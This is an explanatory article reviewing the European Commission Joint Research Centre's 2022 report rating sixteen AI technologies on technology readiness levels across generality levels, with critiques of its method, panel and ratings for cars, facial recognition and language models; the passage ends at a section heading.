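# The European Commission's 2022 reassessment of how ready AI technologies are for use

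## How the report rates an AI technology

Technology readiness levels (TRLs) rate a technology's maturity on a nine-step scale, from basic principles observed (1) to a system proven in real operation (9). NASA developed the scale for space technology, and European research programmes use it to state how far along a funded project should be. In May 2022 the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, published a report that rates sixteen artificial intelligence (AI) technologies on the scale, including machine translation, self-driving cars and large language models. It is the second edition of a December 2020 study that rated twelve.

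Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues (2022), in *AI Watch*, wrote for researchers and companies who need to know which TRL they can promise in project proposals, and for the policymakers and evaluators who judge those proposals. Four of the nine authors worked at the JRC, three at the Universitat Politècnica de València and two at universities in Seville. Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *AI Watch*, devised the method for the first edition, and the second edition repeats their account of it almost word for word.

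Both editions belong to AI Watch, a project the Commission launched in December 2018 to monitor the development, uptake and impact of AI in Europe. The JRC ran it together with the Commission's department for digital policy. One of its tasks was to assess AI's capabilities from published reports, without testing any systems, so the ratings are based on papers, product pages and expert opinion. The project ended in 2022, according to the Commission's *AI Watch* page, and a website called the Scientific AI Hub took its place. No third edition appears to have followed. The newer JRC work that the Commission lists deals with benchmarks and with ways to assess general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

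### The nine levels

NASA used TRLs on and off for years to plan space technology, and other fields later adopted them for all kinds of projects. The Commission adjusted the wording slightly for the funding calls of Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014 to 2020. The JRC authors kept that nine-level scale and added a checklist for each level, adapted from a US Air Force Research Laboratory tool. The levels fall into three groups by where the evidence comes from.

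| Setting | TRL | What must exist |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 1 | Basic principles, reported in the literature |
| Laboratory | 2 | An idea for an application, still speculative |
| Laboratory | 3 | Experimental proof of concept for separate parts |
| Laboratory | 4 | Basic parts that work together in the laboratory |
| Simulated environment | 5 | Integrated parts, validated in conditions close to real ones |
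| Simulated environment | 6 | A prototype that works in such conditions |
| Real operation | 7 | A prototype that works in the operational environment |
| Real operation | 8 | A complete system that meets its requirements and holds any licences it needs |
| Real operation | 9 | The final system in actual use |

The scale has no level 0 for fundamental research, so a capability that nobody knows how to build still receives TRL 1. The authors gave that rating to expert systems (programs that reason from stored knowledge) with broad common sense, but remarked that the work was probably at a stage before TRL 1. TRL 8 includes certification by regulators, so a technology can work well and still be rated below it for legal reasons. If general use exposes a safety flaw in a system at TRL 9, the highest level, the owner may have to withdraw the system and the rating may fall.

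The authors define "AI technology" very loosely, as any scientific or industrial knowledge that comes out of research in a subfield of AI. It can be a method, an application area or a single product. To keep the sample balanced, they divided the field into seven categories (reasoning, learning, communication, perception, planning, robotics and social intelligence) and chose one to four examples from each, mainly by their own judgment of relevance. The sixteenth example is virtual assistants, which draw on several categories.

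### Why a technology has no single level

A driverless train may be ready for a subway line or an airport shuttle but far from ready for the general railway network, so a technology readiness level (TRL) for driverless trains has to specify which trains and where. The report likewise holds that machine translation has no TRL without a stated scope. This problem affects AI more than most engineering because so many AI products become reliable by narrowing the task. The report's standard example is the robot vacuum cleaner, which reached TRL 9 by leaving out nearly everything that cleaning a home involves besides vacuuming. Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, who built a newer readiness scale partly on the JRC's, treat this link between readiness and scope as its distinctive contribution.

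The report rates a technology at nested levels of generality instead of listing every niche and rating each separately. With separate ratings, developers could cover the whole field with unrelated special-purpose products, all at a high TRL, without building anything general. Generality level 1 is a narrow set of tasks and conditions, level 2 contains all of level 1 and more, and so on. A broader level may add new kinds of task or harder conditions, such as noise and poor data. For speech recognition, both a larger vocabulary and more languages count as more general, and the method combines them into one ranking.

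No common scale of generality exists, so the report gives each technology its own. It uses established classifications for machine translation and self-driving cars. For the others, it defines its own levels based on each technology's history, so level 3 for text recognition is unrelated to level 3 for negotiation software.

The readiness-vs-generality chart shows the result, with generality levels on the horizontal axis and the TRL reached at each level on the vertical axis. Both axes show only order, so the step from TRL 3 to TRL 4 need not equal the step from TRL 8 to TRL 9. The report acknowledges that a grid would be more accurate than a graph and that the lines joining the points mean little.

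The report says that the curve "typically" descends. When levels are nested, a system that handles a broad level also handles every narrower level inside it, so the best TRL at the broad level cannot exceed the best TRL at the narrow one. The main finding of both editions, that narrow technologies reach higher TRLs than general ones, therefore follows partly from how the axis works. The informative part of each chart is where the curve drops and how far.

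Each point shows the highest TRL that any research team or company has reached, not the average. The report justifies this choice on the grounds that digital technology spreads fast. Researchers publish openly, share code and change employers, so rivals soon catch up with the leader. A TRL of 9 therefore means that somebody has a working product, however many or few people use it. The report also takes the highest TRL across domains. Software that learns a task from a few demonstrations gets TRL 9 at its second generality level because it succeeded in automating spreadsheets, although it had not succeeded in some other domains.

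The 2022 edition applies this rule unevenly. It gives "an average TRL 7" to cars that drive themselves while a human stands ready to take over. It also keeps the sentence that dates the best performer "as per 2020", though some of its ratings cite events from 2021.

### A full example: transport scheduling

Transport scheduling software produces a timetable from facts such as the frequency of service on each route, expected travel times and the number of vehicles. Planners once did this by hand with diagrams of time against distance, a method that becomes unworkable on a busy network. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues set three generality levels for this software.

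At level 1, the software has all the information in advance and nothing is uncertain. It handles one kind of transport, its developers have built in the features specific to that transport, and the user supplies only the data. The authors found commercial products for trains, flights, buses, ships and road haulage, so they assigned this level TRL 9.

Level 2 adds live information, such as a train running ten minutes late, a vehicle breaking down, passengers requesting a new stop, or a volcanic eruption closing the airspace. The software now needs one part to draw up the original schedule and another to revise it as events come in, shifting vehicles, crews and time slots. It still serves a single kind of transport. The report again cites products on sale, for road traffic, trains and buses, and rates this level TRL 9 as well.

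At the third level, a single system must handle any kind of transport and combine several. A scheduler for a railway station would have to include the rules and constraints of the connecting buses and metro lines, allow for events in the city, and optimise the whole. All these cases share the same mathematics, because timetabling always involves balancing several goals under constraints, but the constraints differ greatly. Truck fleets depend on road traffic, while airlines must plan around winds and the waves of connecting flights at their hubs. The report found general-purpose methods in the research literature that developers were still testing in particular domains, and it rated this level at TRL 3 to 7.

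The example shows how little evidence a rating can rest on. For the first two levels, the report mostly shows that products exist, citing vendors' websites in footnotes, and gives no measure of how well any of them handles a disrupted day. That is enough for TRL 9, which the scale defines by whether a system is in real use. The range at level 3 is harder to reconcile with the method, because the best-performer rule seems to require the top value, 7.

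### Flat and steep curves

The authors use the shape of a technology's chart to judge how it might progress. On a flat curve, readiness falls gradually or hardly at all as generality increases, which suggests that the fundamental ideas exist and that progress can be fairly smooth. If a flat curve stays at middling TRLs, the remaining obstacles may be safety, usability or public expectations. A steep curve drops sharply at some level of generality, where the authors expect that fundamental research is needed. They note that going from TRL 1 to TRL 7 often takes a new idea, whereas raising a benchmark score from 70% to 80% is usually a matter of time.

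The 2022 edition counts these curves as flat:

- recommender systems
- audio-visual content generation
- massive multi-modal models (large language models and related models that also handle images, sound or other data)
- facial recognition
- transport scheduling
- self-driving cars
- logistic robots
- inspection and maintenance robots

It counts these as steep:

- expert systems
- apprentices by demonstration (software that learns by watching someone perform a task)
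- text recognition
- home cleaning robots
- negotiation agents (software that bargains or trades on its own)

Machine translation, speech recognition and virtual assistants appear in neither list, though the report later describes the curve for virtual assistants as steep.

No stated threshold separates the groups, and the sorting looks partly a matter of judgement. Transport scheduling falls from TRL 9 to a range of 3 to 7 in one step and counts as flat. Text recognition, going by the prose, runs 9, 9, 5 to 9, and 2 to 6 across its four levels, which is if anything a gentler decline, and it counts as steep. (The caption of its chart disagrees with the prose and has readiness falling one level earlier.)

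A larger difficulty, which the report acknowledges, is that the shape of the curve depends on where the levels are drawn. Splitting one demanding level into two or three smaller steps can make a steep drop gradual, with no change in the technology. The third level of transport scheduling, for instance, could become "two linked modes" followed by "all modes". The report sees a practical use for such splits, because an intermediate step can give companies something to sell and so fund the next stage of research. But they weaken the charts as forecasts, since a steep curve may reflect either a hard scientific problem or a coarse scale. A flat curve may also reflect a lack of investment, because if no level reaches TRL 9, there may be no industry yet with money to invest. Carmakers are an exception, since they were rich long before they worked on self-driving.

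### The expert panel and the error bars

The authors drafted each rating from the scientific and industrial literature, then passed it to a panel of specialists. The panellists estimated TRLs with the same checklist and pointed out relevant publications. The authors drew a vertical error bar on the chart where the panellists disagreed with the draft, where information was incomplete, where the definition of a TRL or a generality level was vague, or where they themselves lacked expertise.

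These bars are not confidence intervals. The authors hoped that other groups would repeat the exercise and provide the range of opinions needed to calculate real ones. Some bars show differences between systems rather than doubt. For expert systems that update their own knowledge, the bar runs from TRL 5 to TRL 9 partly because some such systems were prototypes and others were on the market.

Both editions call the panel independent. The 2020 edition thanks sixteen panellists, and the 2022 edition thanks the same people except Filipe Jones Mourao, a Commission specialist in AI and robotics. Nobody new joined, although the 2022 edition added two families of robots, generated media and large language models. Ten of the remaining fifteen worked at the Universitat Politècnica de València, as did three of the nine authors, and three more at the Commission. Carlos Monserrat appears in 2022 as both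 a panellist and an author. None of this makes a particular rating wrong, and the authors are open about who took part. But the panel was more like a group of colleagues than an outside check, so its agreement with the authors deserves less weight than the word "independent" suggests.

### Limits that the authors set out

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues acknowledge that a larger panel with more training in TRLs would have given more robust results. They note that they did not use the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and revise their estimates after seeing the group's replies.

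The report also does not tie TRLs to benchmark scores, though it suggests some rough matches: a driving benchmark could count as evidence for TRL 7, and a contest on real cases for TRL 8. Choosing a pass mark is difficult. A face recognition system that scores 70% might be good enough for some uses, but if most of its errors fall on noisy pictures, it has in effect failed at one kind of task and belongs at a lower generality level. The report favours a threshold nearer 99%, but even then a developer could tune a system to the test without solving the real problem.

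The 2022 reassessment also excludes deployment costs, labour markets, regulatory delay and public acceptance, and it warns that readiness does not guarantee success. Regulation is not fully excluded, however, because TRL 8 requires certification. The reassessment notes that facial recognition in public places, for example, needs prior approval in Europe and the United States to reach TRL 8.

Other gradings of AI measure different things. Lavin and Renard's *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML* (2020) offers ten levels (0 to 9) for reviewing a single project. Work can move back a level, and a system is only as ready as its least ready part, whereas the JRC rates a whole technology by its best performer. Vasquez and colleagues criticise the JRC scale for having no criteria specific to AI, such as data quality or the legality of using the data. In their version, a product reaches level 9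 only if someone monitors it for declining performance. The "Levels of AGI" framework, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023 according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), also has an axis for generality, but its other axis measures skill relative to humans. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) summarises the framework as placing the chess computer Deep Blue at level 4 of 5 among narrow systems, regardless of whether anyone could buy it. The OECD's AI Capability Indicators of 2025 likewise compare AI with human abilities, on five-level scales for nine areas such as language and vision. Of all these, the JRC's charts come closest to showing a funder how broad a version of a whole technology already works outside the laboratory.

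The report raises a concern about how funders would use TRL ratings. Many calls since Horizon 2020 require a particular TRL, which gives teams good reason to solve a simplified problem, in one domain of their own choosing, with many special adjustments. The project then reaches its TRL, but the method may not work anywhere else. The report considers this most serious in programmes meant for emerging technologies, and says any claim that a method would carry over to other domains should be stated explicitly for evaluators to judge. The Commission still tracks its spending by TRL. In the joint undertakings of Horizon Europe, the successor programme, projects at TRL 4 to 6 received 68% of EU contributions and projects at TRL 7 or above received 29%, according to ERA-LEARN's *EC Report on Technology Readiness Levels (TRL) to analyse Technology Progression* (2025). Those shares don't show whether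 the funded methods would work in other domains.

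## What changed from 2020: self-driving cars, facial recognition and the rest

Ten of the twelve technologies that Martínez-Plumed and colleagues rated in 2020 have the same ratings in the 2022 edition. The authors re-rated self-driving cars, and for facial recognition they replaced the three generality levels with five new ones. Of the two, only the ratings for cars can be compared directly, because a different TRL shows a change in readiness only where the definition of the generality level stayed the same.

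The table gives each technology's TRLs from its narrowest generality level to its broadest. The TRLs come from the authors' main text, except those marked with a dagger, which appear only in a chart caption.

| Technology | 2020 edition | 2022 edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | 9; 5–9; 1 | 9; 5–9; 1 | Unchanged |
| Recommender systems | 9; 9; 2–6; 2–4 | 9; 9; 2–6; 2–4 | Unchanged |
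| Apprentices by demonstration | 9; 9; 2 | 9; 9; 2 | Unchanged |
| Machine translation | 9; 9; 9; 1–3; 1 | 9; 9; 9; 1–3; 1 | Unchanged |
| Speech recognition | 9; 9; 3–7; 1–3 | 9; 9; 3–7; 1–3 | Unchanged |
| Facial recognition | 9; 7–9; 1–3 | 9; 9; 5–9; 3–5†; 1–4† | Redefined levels |
| Text recognition | 9; 9; 5–9; 2–6 | 9; 9; 5–9; 2–6 | Unchanged |
| Transport scheduling | 9; 9; 3–7 | 9; 9; 3–7 | Unchanged |
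| Self-driving cars (SAE levels 0 to 5) | 9; 9; 9; 8; 5–7†; 1–3 | 9; 9; 9; 5–9 (average 7); 4–7 (mostly 5); 2–4 | New rating |
| Home cleaning robots | 9; 3; 1 | 9; 3; 1 | Unchanged |
| Negotiation agents | 9; 3–5; 1–3 | 9; 3–5; 1–3 | Unchanged |
| Virtual assistants | 9; 7–9; 1–3 | 9; 7–9; 1–3 | Unchanged |

An unchanged rating is weak evidence that a technology did not advance. The authors present the 2022 edition as an update of all twelve assessments, but in the ten entries whose ratings did not change, they mostly corrected the English. In the entry on learning by demonstration, for example, they changed "apes" to "primates" and "bike brake" to "bicycle brake" but kept the same examples and citations.

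Recommender systems follow the usual pattern. They reach TRL 9 when they work from clicks, purchases and hidden patterns in that data, but are still in research when they must balance competing aims such as novelty and relevance, or propose products that don't exist yet. Negotiation agents reach TRL 9 as bots that trade shares or currencies under fixed rules, although the authors question whether the bots make any money for their owners. Agents that face opponents who bluff, lie or change their goals remain at TRL 1 to 3.

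### Self-driving cars

For cars, the 2022 edition uses the six levels of driving automation defined by SAE International, an engineering standards body. The 2020 edition used the same levels but credited them to the US road safety agency.

Up to SAE level 2, the driver remains responsible. At level 1 the car controls either steering or speed, and at level 2 it controls both while the driver supervises. A level 3 car drives itself under set conditions, but a person must be ready to take over on request. These conditions, called the operational design domain, can include the type of road, speed, weather, light and mapped area. At level 4 nobody has to take over, because the car can bring itself to a safe state when it reaches the limits of its domain. A level 5 car has no such limits and can go wherever a typical skilled driver could.

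Both editions put levels 0 to 2 at TRL 9, since adaptive cruise control, lane keeping and automatic parking are on sale. The authors give Tesla's Autopilot, a level 2 system, the same rating, though they acknowledge that some drivers have relied on it too much, with fatal consequences. A safety flaw can disqualify a product from TRL 9 on their scale, but they attribute these deaths to misuse.

Level 3 rose from TRL 8 to TRL 9 under the best-performer rule, although the 2022 reassessment gives it an average of 7. The 2020 rating was TRL 8 because Audi and other carmakers had announced level 3 cars for 2018 and then failed to launch them, partly for legal reasons. A United Nations regulation then opened a route to approval for automated lane keeping at up to 60 km/h, and in November 2020 Honda received approval in Japan for a system that drives in traffic jams. The reassessment concludes that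 traffic-jam systems have reached TRL 9, though on a limited scale. The average is lower because it includes faster motorway systems, which can change lanes and overtake but were still prototypes at TRL 5 to 7.

The assessment of level 4 has a larger problem. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues place it between TRL 4 and TRL 7, most commonly at 5, and write that no commercial level 4 system exists anywhere because no legal framework supports one. Germany had just passed a law but would not issue its first permits until 2022. Yet a few paragraphs later, they report that Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, has run driverless taxis in the suburbs of Phoenix since late 2020, and call this one of the greatest achievements in autonomous driving so far.

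The 2022 reassessment notes that Waymo had few vehicles in Phoenix and a very structured environment. Neither point lowers the rating under the reassessment's own method, because a product can be at TRL 9 with few users and restricted conditions are part of the definition of level 4. The legal argument is also weak, since Waymo could hardly have offered the public a taxi service for months without permission to operate in Arizona. Level 4 therefore belonged at TRL 9, or at TRL 7 on the stricter view that Phoenix was still a trial. TRL 5 describes a typical system, which is not what the chart is meant to show. Waymo has since opened driverless services to the public in other cities, including San Francisco and Los Angeles, so the stricter view is now hard to defend.

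The apparent rise at level 5, from TRL 1 to 3 to TRL 2 to 4, is no more reliable. The 2020 assessment cited Waymo's empty-seat cars in Arizona and Nuro's delivery vehicles as proofs of concept for level 5. The 2022 reassessment moved both companies to level 4, which covers vehicles confined to particular areas. Its new evidence for level 5 is mainly simulation and "shadow mode", in which driving software runs in the background while a person drives. It also calls level 5 somewhat ill-defined and says that solid estimates are not possible. That is a good reason to read little into a shift of one step.

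SAE levels are an awkward measure of generality because they describe how much the human must do rather than where the car can go. The 2020 report acknowledges that a scale could have been built from the range of situations a car handles. The 2022 report gives examples that don't fit a nested scale: the same lane-keeping system might be level 4 on a well-lit motorway, level 3 at night and level 2 in rain. A taxi confined to a few mapped suburbs ranks above a cruise control that works on motorways across a continent. A taxi company that expands from one city to ten stays at the same position on the chart, although the generality axis should record that kind of broadening.

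### Facial recognition

A facial recognition system finds a face in an image, reduces it to a set of measurements called a biometric template, and compares this with stored templates. If the similarity score passes a threshold, the system reports a match.

In 2020 Martínez-Plumed and colleagues defined the generality levels by how much the operator controlled. Good frontal pictures of a still person were at TRL 9, settings with controlled light and cameras but uncontrolled people were at 7 to 9, and fully uncontrolled scenes were at 1 to 3. These levels also included guessing a person's age or gender. The 2022 levels deal only with identity:

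| Level | What the system must do | TRL in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check one cooperative person against one claimed identity, as when unlocking a phone | 9 |
| 2 | Search a database for a face in a controlled setting, such as a building entrance | 9 |
| 3 | Do so in crowds, with small, badly lit, turned or partly hidden faces | 5–9 |
| 4 | Do so with high accuracy whatever the person's age, gender or ethnicity | 3–5 |
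| 5 | Do all this when a medical mask covers up to 60% of the face | 1–4 |

The most comparable facial recognition levels in the two editions are the broadest level of 2020 and level 4 of 2022. Both require recognition in uncontrolled scenes that works across races and sexes, and the rating rose from TRL 1–3 to TRL 3–5. This may reflect some progress, but the 2020 level also covered age and gender estimation and very incomplete images, so part of the increase could come from an easier definition.

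The range of TRL 5 to 9 for facial recognition in crowds is based on several kinds of evidence. Saturated scores on public benchmarks count as TRL 5. Taking part in a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) test, which has time limits and uses photographs of more than 8 million people, counts as TRL 7. Trials at bus stations, airports and stadiums put some systems at 7 or 8, and surveillance systems in China, India and Uruguay are at 9. Under the best-performer rule, the rating would be 9 rather than a range.

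That figure would be of little use to a European funder. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places except for narrow purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. Even then, they normally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority. A product at TRL 9 in the Shanghai metro may therefore have almost no lawful police use in a European metro, and a chart of the best performer worldwide doesn't show that difference.

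The rating for fairness rests largely on another NIST test. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues report that false acceptance rates in that test varied by a factor of up to 100 between races. A false acceptance means the system takes one person for another. The researchers attribute the variation to the training data, since popular collections of face images are up to 90% white and up to 75% male. They conclude that current models are not ready for operational use.

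This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the TRL 9 rating at level 1. The authors justify the reliability of phone unlocking and border checks partly by their very low false acceptance rates. If those rates are many times higher for some groups, the technology is less reliable for them than the rating suggests. Unequal error rates are a problem for the simplest uses of facial recognition as well as for its use on crowds, but the scale takes them into account only from level 4 upwards. The factor of 100 is also an upper limit, and the authors do not report how evenly the best algorithm performed across groups, although their own rule would require it.

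The rating for recognising masked faces is even harder to justify. NIST tested about 200 algorithms by adding synthetic masks to real border-crossing photographs. According to the authors' summary, algorithms from after the pandemic began did better than older ones but still failed to authenticate between 10% and 40% of masked images. The authors treat this as a laboratory test, at TRL 4, but also note that several vendors had already announced products for masked faces.

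NIST's mask test compared one face with one claimed identity, so it was a harder version of level 1. Level 5 also requires recognising masked faces in crowds, without demographic bias. Because a level cannot be readier than the one nested inside it, level 5 could not have been rated above TRL 5, however well the algorithms handled masks. A door system that recognised masked staff perfectly but made more errors with some ethnic groups would fail level 4 and get no credit at level 5 for handling masks. Masks and fairness are separate difficulties, and either can arise at a phone, a door or a railway station. Rating them separately at each of the first three levels would have been more informative, and would have kept a requirement that arose in March 2020 from defining the highest level of the whole technology.

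### Text recognition

Text recognition has four levels. The first covers characters on structured documents, such as cheques and passports, the second free-form handwritten characters, the third whole handwritten words, and the fourth ancient or damaged texts that only experts can read, or that nobody can. The mismatch between the prose and the caption starts at the second level and was already present in the 2020 edition.

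| Level | Prose | Caption |
|---|---|---|
| Characters on structured documents | 9 | 9 |
| Free-form handwritten characters | 9 | 5–9 |
| Free-form handwritten words | 5–9 | 2–6 |
| Ancient or damaged texts | 2–6 | "very low" |

The prose is the better guide, though its case for the second level is weak. The report cites accuracy of 97% to 99%, but for capital letters and digits on structured forms, and it says the software fails on joined handwriting, which the second level includes. But it also names Google products that read free-form handwriting, including Google Docs and the Lens app. Each level includes the ones below it, so a product that handles whole words at TRL 9 puts the level below at TRL 9 too.

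In February 2024 the Vesuvius Challenge, a prize contest, gave its main award to three students who had recovered passages from a damaged scroll found at Herculaneum. The eruption of AD 79 had turned the papyrus to charcoal, and nobody could open it without destroying it. The students used X-ray scans that software had converted into a flat surface, and trained models to find traces of ink on it. Scholars then read the Greek. In the report's terms, this looks like a prototype working on real material, or TRL 7, for one kind of object. It does not raise the level for damaged texts as a whole to 7, because the definition covers texts in any format and includes interpretation, which the scholars did here.

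### Signs of a partial revision

The authors wrote a new caption only for facial recognition and carried over the other eleven almost unchanged, so the text-recognition mismatch remained. The machine translation caption has the same misprint in both editions, "TRW" for TRL. In the self-driving car caption, the authors changed the name of the standard but not the ratings. It still puts levels 3 and 4 at TRL 5 to 7, while the new prose puts level 3 at TRL 5 to 9 and level 4 at TRL 4 to 7. The caption had already contradicted the prose in 2020, when the prose put level 3 at TRL 8.

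The 2022 edition contains other leftovers from 2020. The discussion still compares "the twelve AI technologies", although there are now sixteen, and the introduction to the communication category mentions two technologies, although three follow. Several cross-references keep their old chart numbers, so the one for facial recognition points to the chart for speech recognition, and the one for virtual assistants points to the chart for cleaning robots. The new material also shows signs of haste, since both charts for inspection robots have the caption written for warehouse robots.

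The 2022 edition corrects one serious error in the 2020 abstract, which said that "low TRLs" were still out of reach for more general capabilities. This was the opposite of the main finding, and the 2022 abstract has "high TRLs" instead. The JRC's catalogue entry for the 2020 edition still has the original wording.

These leftovers matter most for dating the ratings. The method section still has the phrase "as per 2020", and the chart of virtual assistants over time stops at 2020. The entry on cars is newer, but it describes Germany's first permits as still to come and a July 2021 standard as recent, so it was probably written in the second half of 2021. Anyone who cites the May 2022 edition for one of the ten unchanged technologies is in practice citing a judgement from 2020.

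## Language models, generated media and virtual assistants

Five of the ten technologies whose ratings stayed the same in 2022 deal with language or general knowledge: machine translation, speech recognition, expert systems, learning by demonstration and virtual assistants. The 2022 edition also added an entry for a type of model that was starting to do parts of all five tasks. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues rated it separately and left the older entries unchanged, so the same ability can have different ratings in different chapters.

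### Massive multi-modal models

A language model estimates how likely a sequence of words is and can write by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. Developers train it on very large collections of text without labelling examples by hand. The models in the new entry, including OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020, use a design called the transformer. Its central mechanism, attention, weighs every word in a passage by its relevance to the prediction, whereas earlier designs depended more on word position.

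The quality of the text impressed the authors less than the way the models learn. GPT-3 could take on a task after a handful of examples, although nobody had trained it for that task. They defined three generality levels:

| Level | What the model must do | TRL | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adapt to language tasks across subjects, situations and languages | "High", with no number | GPT-3 |
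| 2 | Learn other kinds of task, with inputs such as images, sound and video | 3–5 | DALL-E and CLIP |
| 3 | Reason and use common sense about physics, causes, time and other minds | 1–3 | Early research |

The word "high" comes from the chart's caption. Neither the caption nor the text gives a figure, even though OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3, which the scale would normally count as real operation. The report notes that the leading multilingual models covered about 100 languages each, and that it was unclear how well they handled dialect, degrees of formality or languages with little written text.

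At level 2, researchers had applied transformers to speech, tables, protein sequences and molecules. The best-known results were OpenAI's DALL-E, which draws a picture from a written description, and CLIP, which matches pictures with descriptions and can steer an image generator. The reassessment still classed the field as early-stage, because most of the work used ordinary colour images and a few standard vision tasks.

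The 2022 reassessment rated reasoning lowest because models "tend to focus solely on predicting the next low-level steps". People often plan a solution to a hard problem first and fill in the steps later. The reassessment described models as lacking this ability, partly because few datasets record high-level reasoning. Mathematical proof is a fair test of the rating, since one of the works cited here is by Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, who in 2020 trained a language model to prove theorems by proposing one proof step at a time.

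The table of technologies at the front of the 2022 edition lists this entry as "Natural Language Generation". That name fits only the first level and may be left over from a narrower plan.

### Audio-visual generation

The other new entry in this group covers software that creates images, sound and video. One of the two main methods Martínez-Plumed and colleagues describe is the generative adversarial network, in which two neural networks train against each other. The first produces images, the second classifies images as real or generated, and the results help to correct the first. Such networks made pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in 2014 and faces of non-existent people at 1,024 by 1,024 by 2019.

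A variational autoencoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers and learns to rebuild the image from it. Training arranges these lists smoothly, so a new list from the same range also produces an image, though often a blurry one. A later version uses a fixed library of codes, which a transformer can arrange much as it arranges words. This makes it possible to combine text with pictures.

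The first generality level covers simple changes to one kind of content, such as sharpening a photograph, adding colour or ageing a face. It is at TRL 9 because Adobe and Instagram already offered such features. The second level covers moving or synchronised content that must stay consistent. In the text, lip-synchronised deepfakes, synthetic voices and generated songs are at TRL 5 to 7, while removing objects from pictures and transferring one person's movements to another are at TRL 7 to 9. According to the caption, the level reaches TRL 9 "but still as prototype developments", although a prototype is at TRL 7 at most.

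At the third level, a system must be able to create any image or sound, including artwork and plausible combinations of unrelated ideas, and must go beyond its training material. The caption gives this level a TRL of 1 to 5, but the text gives 2 to 6, and the report does not explain the difference. The evidence is DALL-E and CLIP, the same two systems used to support a range of 3 to 5 in the previous entry.

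The low rating for level 3 was out of date almost immediately. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022, a month before the JRC published its report, and opened it to everyone that September. Two rival image generators, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, became available to the public that summer. In May 2025 Google introduced Veo 3, which makes video with matching dialogue and sound effects from a written prompt. These products are in real use and do what the JRC gave as examples of level 3. The low rating holds only if "beyond the training material" is read strictly, and outsiders can hardly check that condition for a model trained on a large part of the internet.

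### The older language technologies

For the broadest level of each older technology, the authors gave an outlook as well as a rating:

| Technology | Broadest level | TRL | The authors' outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | High-quality translation of any text without human help | 1 | A "utopia" in the short or medium term |
| Speech recognition | Understanding speech as a native speaker does, in many languages and poor conditions | 1–3 | Noise and accents fairly soon, emotion and intention much later |
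| Virtual assistants | Conversation on any topic, with anticipation of the user's needs | 1–3 | Possibly rapid progress |
| Expert systems | Broad knowledge and common sense | 1 | Fundamental research needed |
| Learning by demonstration | Any task, from very few examples | 2 | No near-term breakthrough |

Machine translation has five levels, taken from an established classification. In the first two, a person and a computer share the work. The third is automatic translation that conveys the gist, as Google Translate does. The fourth is automatic high-quality translation in a restricted field, and the fifth is the same in any field. Readiness falls from TRL 9 at the third level to TRL 1–3 at the fourth, where automatic translation must be high quality rather than rough. The authors concede that much of this scale measures autonomy and quality rather than generality.

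The assessment does not define high quality, beyond saying that machines could not satisfactorily replace specialist translators of complex texts. A rating of TRL 1 to 3 was too low for restricted fields even in 2020. For about two decades, until 2001, Canada's weather service used a program called METEO to translate its forecasts from English into French, and human revisers changed only a small share of the output. Weather forecasts are about as restricted as a field can be, but the fourth level requires only a restricted field. The case for TRL 1 at the fifth level was stronger. The example given was literature, where a translator has to handle metaphor, humour and fine differences between synonyms.

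The European Commission's 2022 reassessment predicted that larger datasets and models would enable speech recognition to deal with noise, accents and complicated sentences in the short or medium term. It described recognising what a speaker means from tone, pauses or emotion as a more distant goal. The broadest level of speech recognition includes both abilities, so its readiness rating would stay low even if transcription became nearly perfect.

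The expert-systems entry is the most pessimistic. According to the authors, even research had produced nothing resembling true common-sense reasoning. Language programs were doing well on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a program can use context to work out what a pronoun refers to, but the authors agreed with critics who doubted that high scores showed common sense.

Learning by demonstration is limited here to simple, discrete actions, such as those in a video game or a spreadsheet. For example, Excel's Flash Fill works out a formula from one or two cells the user has filled in. It needs so few examples because its developers built knowledge of the task into a special-purpose programming language. Each new task needs its own language. At the broadest level, a single system would have to supply its own background knowledge for any office task. The authors thought this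 might depend on symbolic representations of knowledge, a problem researchers had already worked on for decades, so the authors did not expect TRL 9 soon.

### One model with several ratings

The Commission's 2022 reassessment says in its entry on multi-modal models that GPT-3 can answer questions, summarise, translate and write code in a way that is almost indistinguishable from a human's. But it also puts automatic high-quality translation at TRL 1 to 3 in restricted fields and at TRL 1 elsewhere. The simplest way to reconcile the two is to treat the claim about GPT-3 as too broad. The study cited for it, by Elizabeth Clark and colleagues, asked people to tell GPT-3's English stories, news articles and recipes from human ones. It did not test translation, which can be fluent and still misstate the original.

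That argument supports the low rating for translation in 2022, but the report does not make it. The report reprints the translation entry from Martínez-Plumed and colleagues' 2020 edition without discussing what the new models meant for it.

Learning by demonstration has a similar problem. Its broadest level requires a system with wide background knowledge that can pick up tasks in any field from very few examples. This level is rated TRL 2, which means a speculative idea with no experiment behind it. Yet GPT-3 is praised in the new entry for much the same ability, and the OpenAI paper cited there is titled *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. GPT-3 worked from written examples, which are much easier to follow than a recording of someone at a desk, but it was at least an experimental proof of concept. Common sense is rated TRL 1 as a property of expert systems and TRL 1 to 3 as a property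 of multi-modal models.

Separate ratings are still useful when one model does many jobs. A court that needs an interpreter has to know how often the software mistranslates testimony, and it can't judge that from how well the model summarises. But the ratings are hard to keep up to date. When five technologies depend on the same model, improving it can change all five charts at once, and a panel that reviews the charts one by one, or reprints some of them, will miss this. The charts also measure how broad each technology is within its own field, so they can't show the breadth of a system whose main strength is working across fields.

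The 2022 reassessment expected AI technologies to merge, but in a different order from the one developers followed. It did not require even the most advanced virtual assistants to reason in complex ways or make sophisticated decisions, because it assigned those abilities to expert systems and planning software. Once these had matured separately, companies might build them into assistants. In practice, developers trained general models first, then used them to build assistants, translators and programming tools.

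### Virtual assistants from 2000 to 2020

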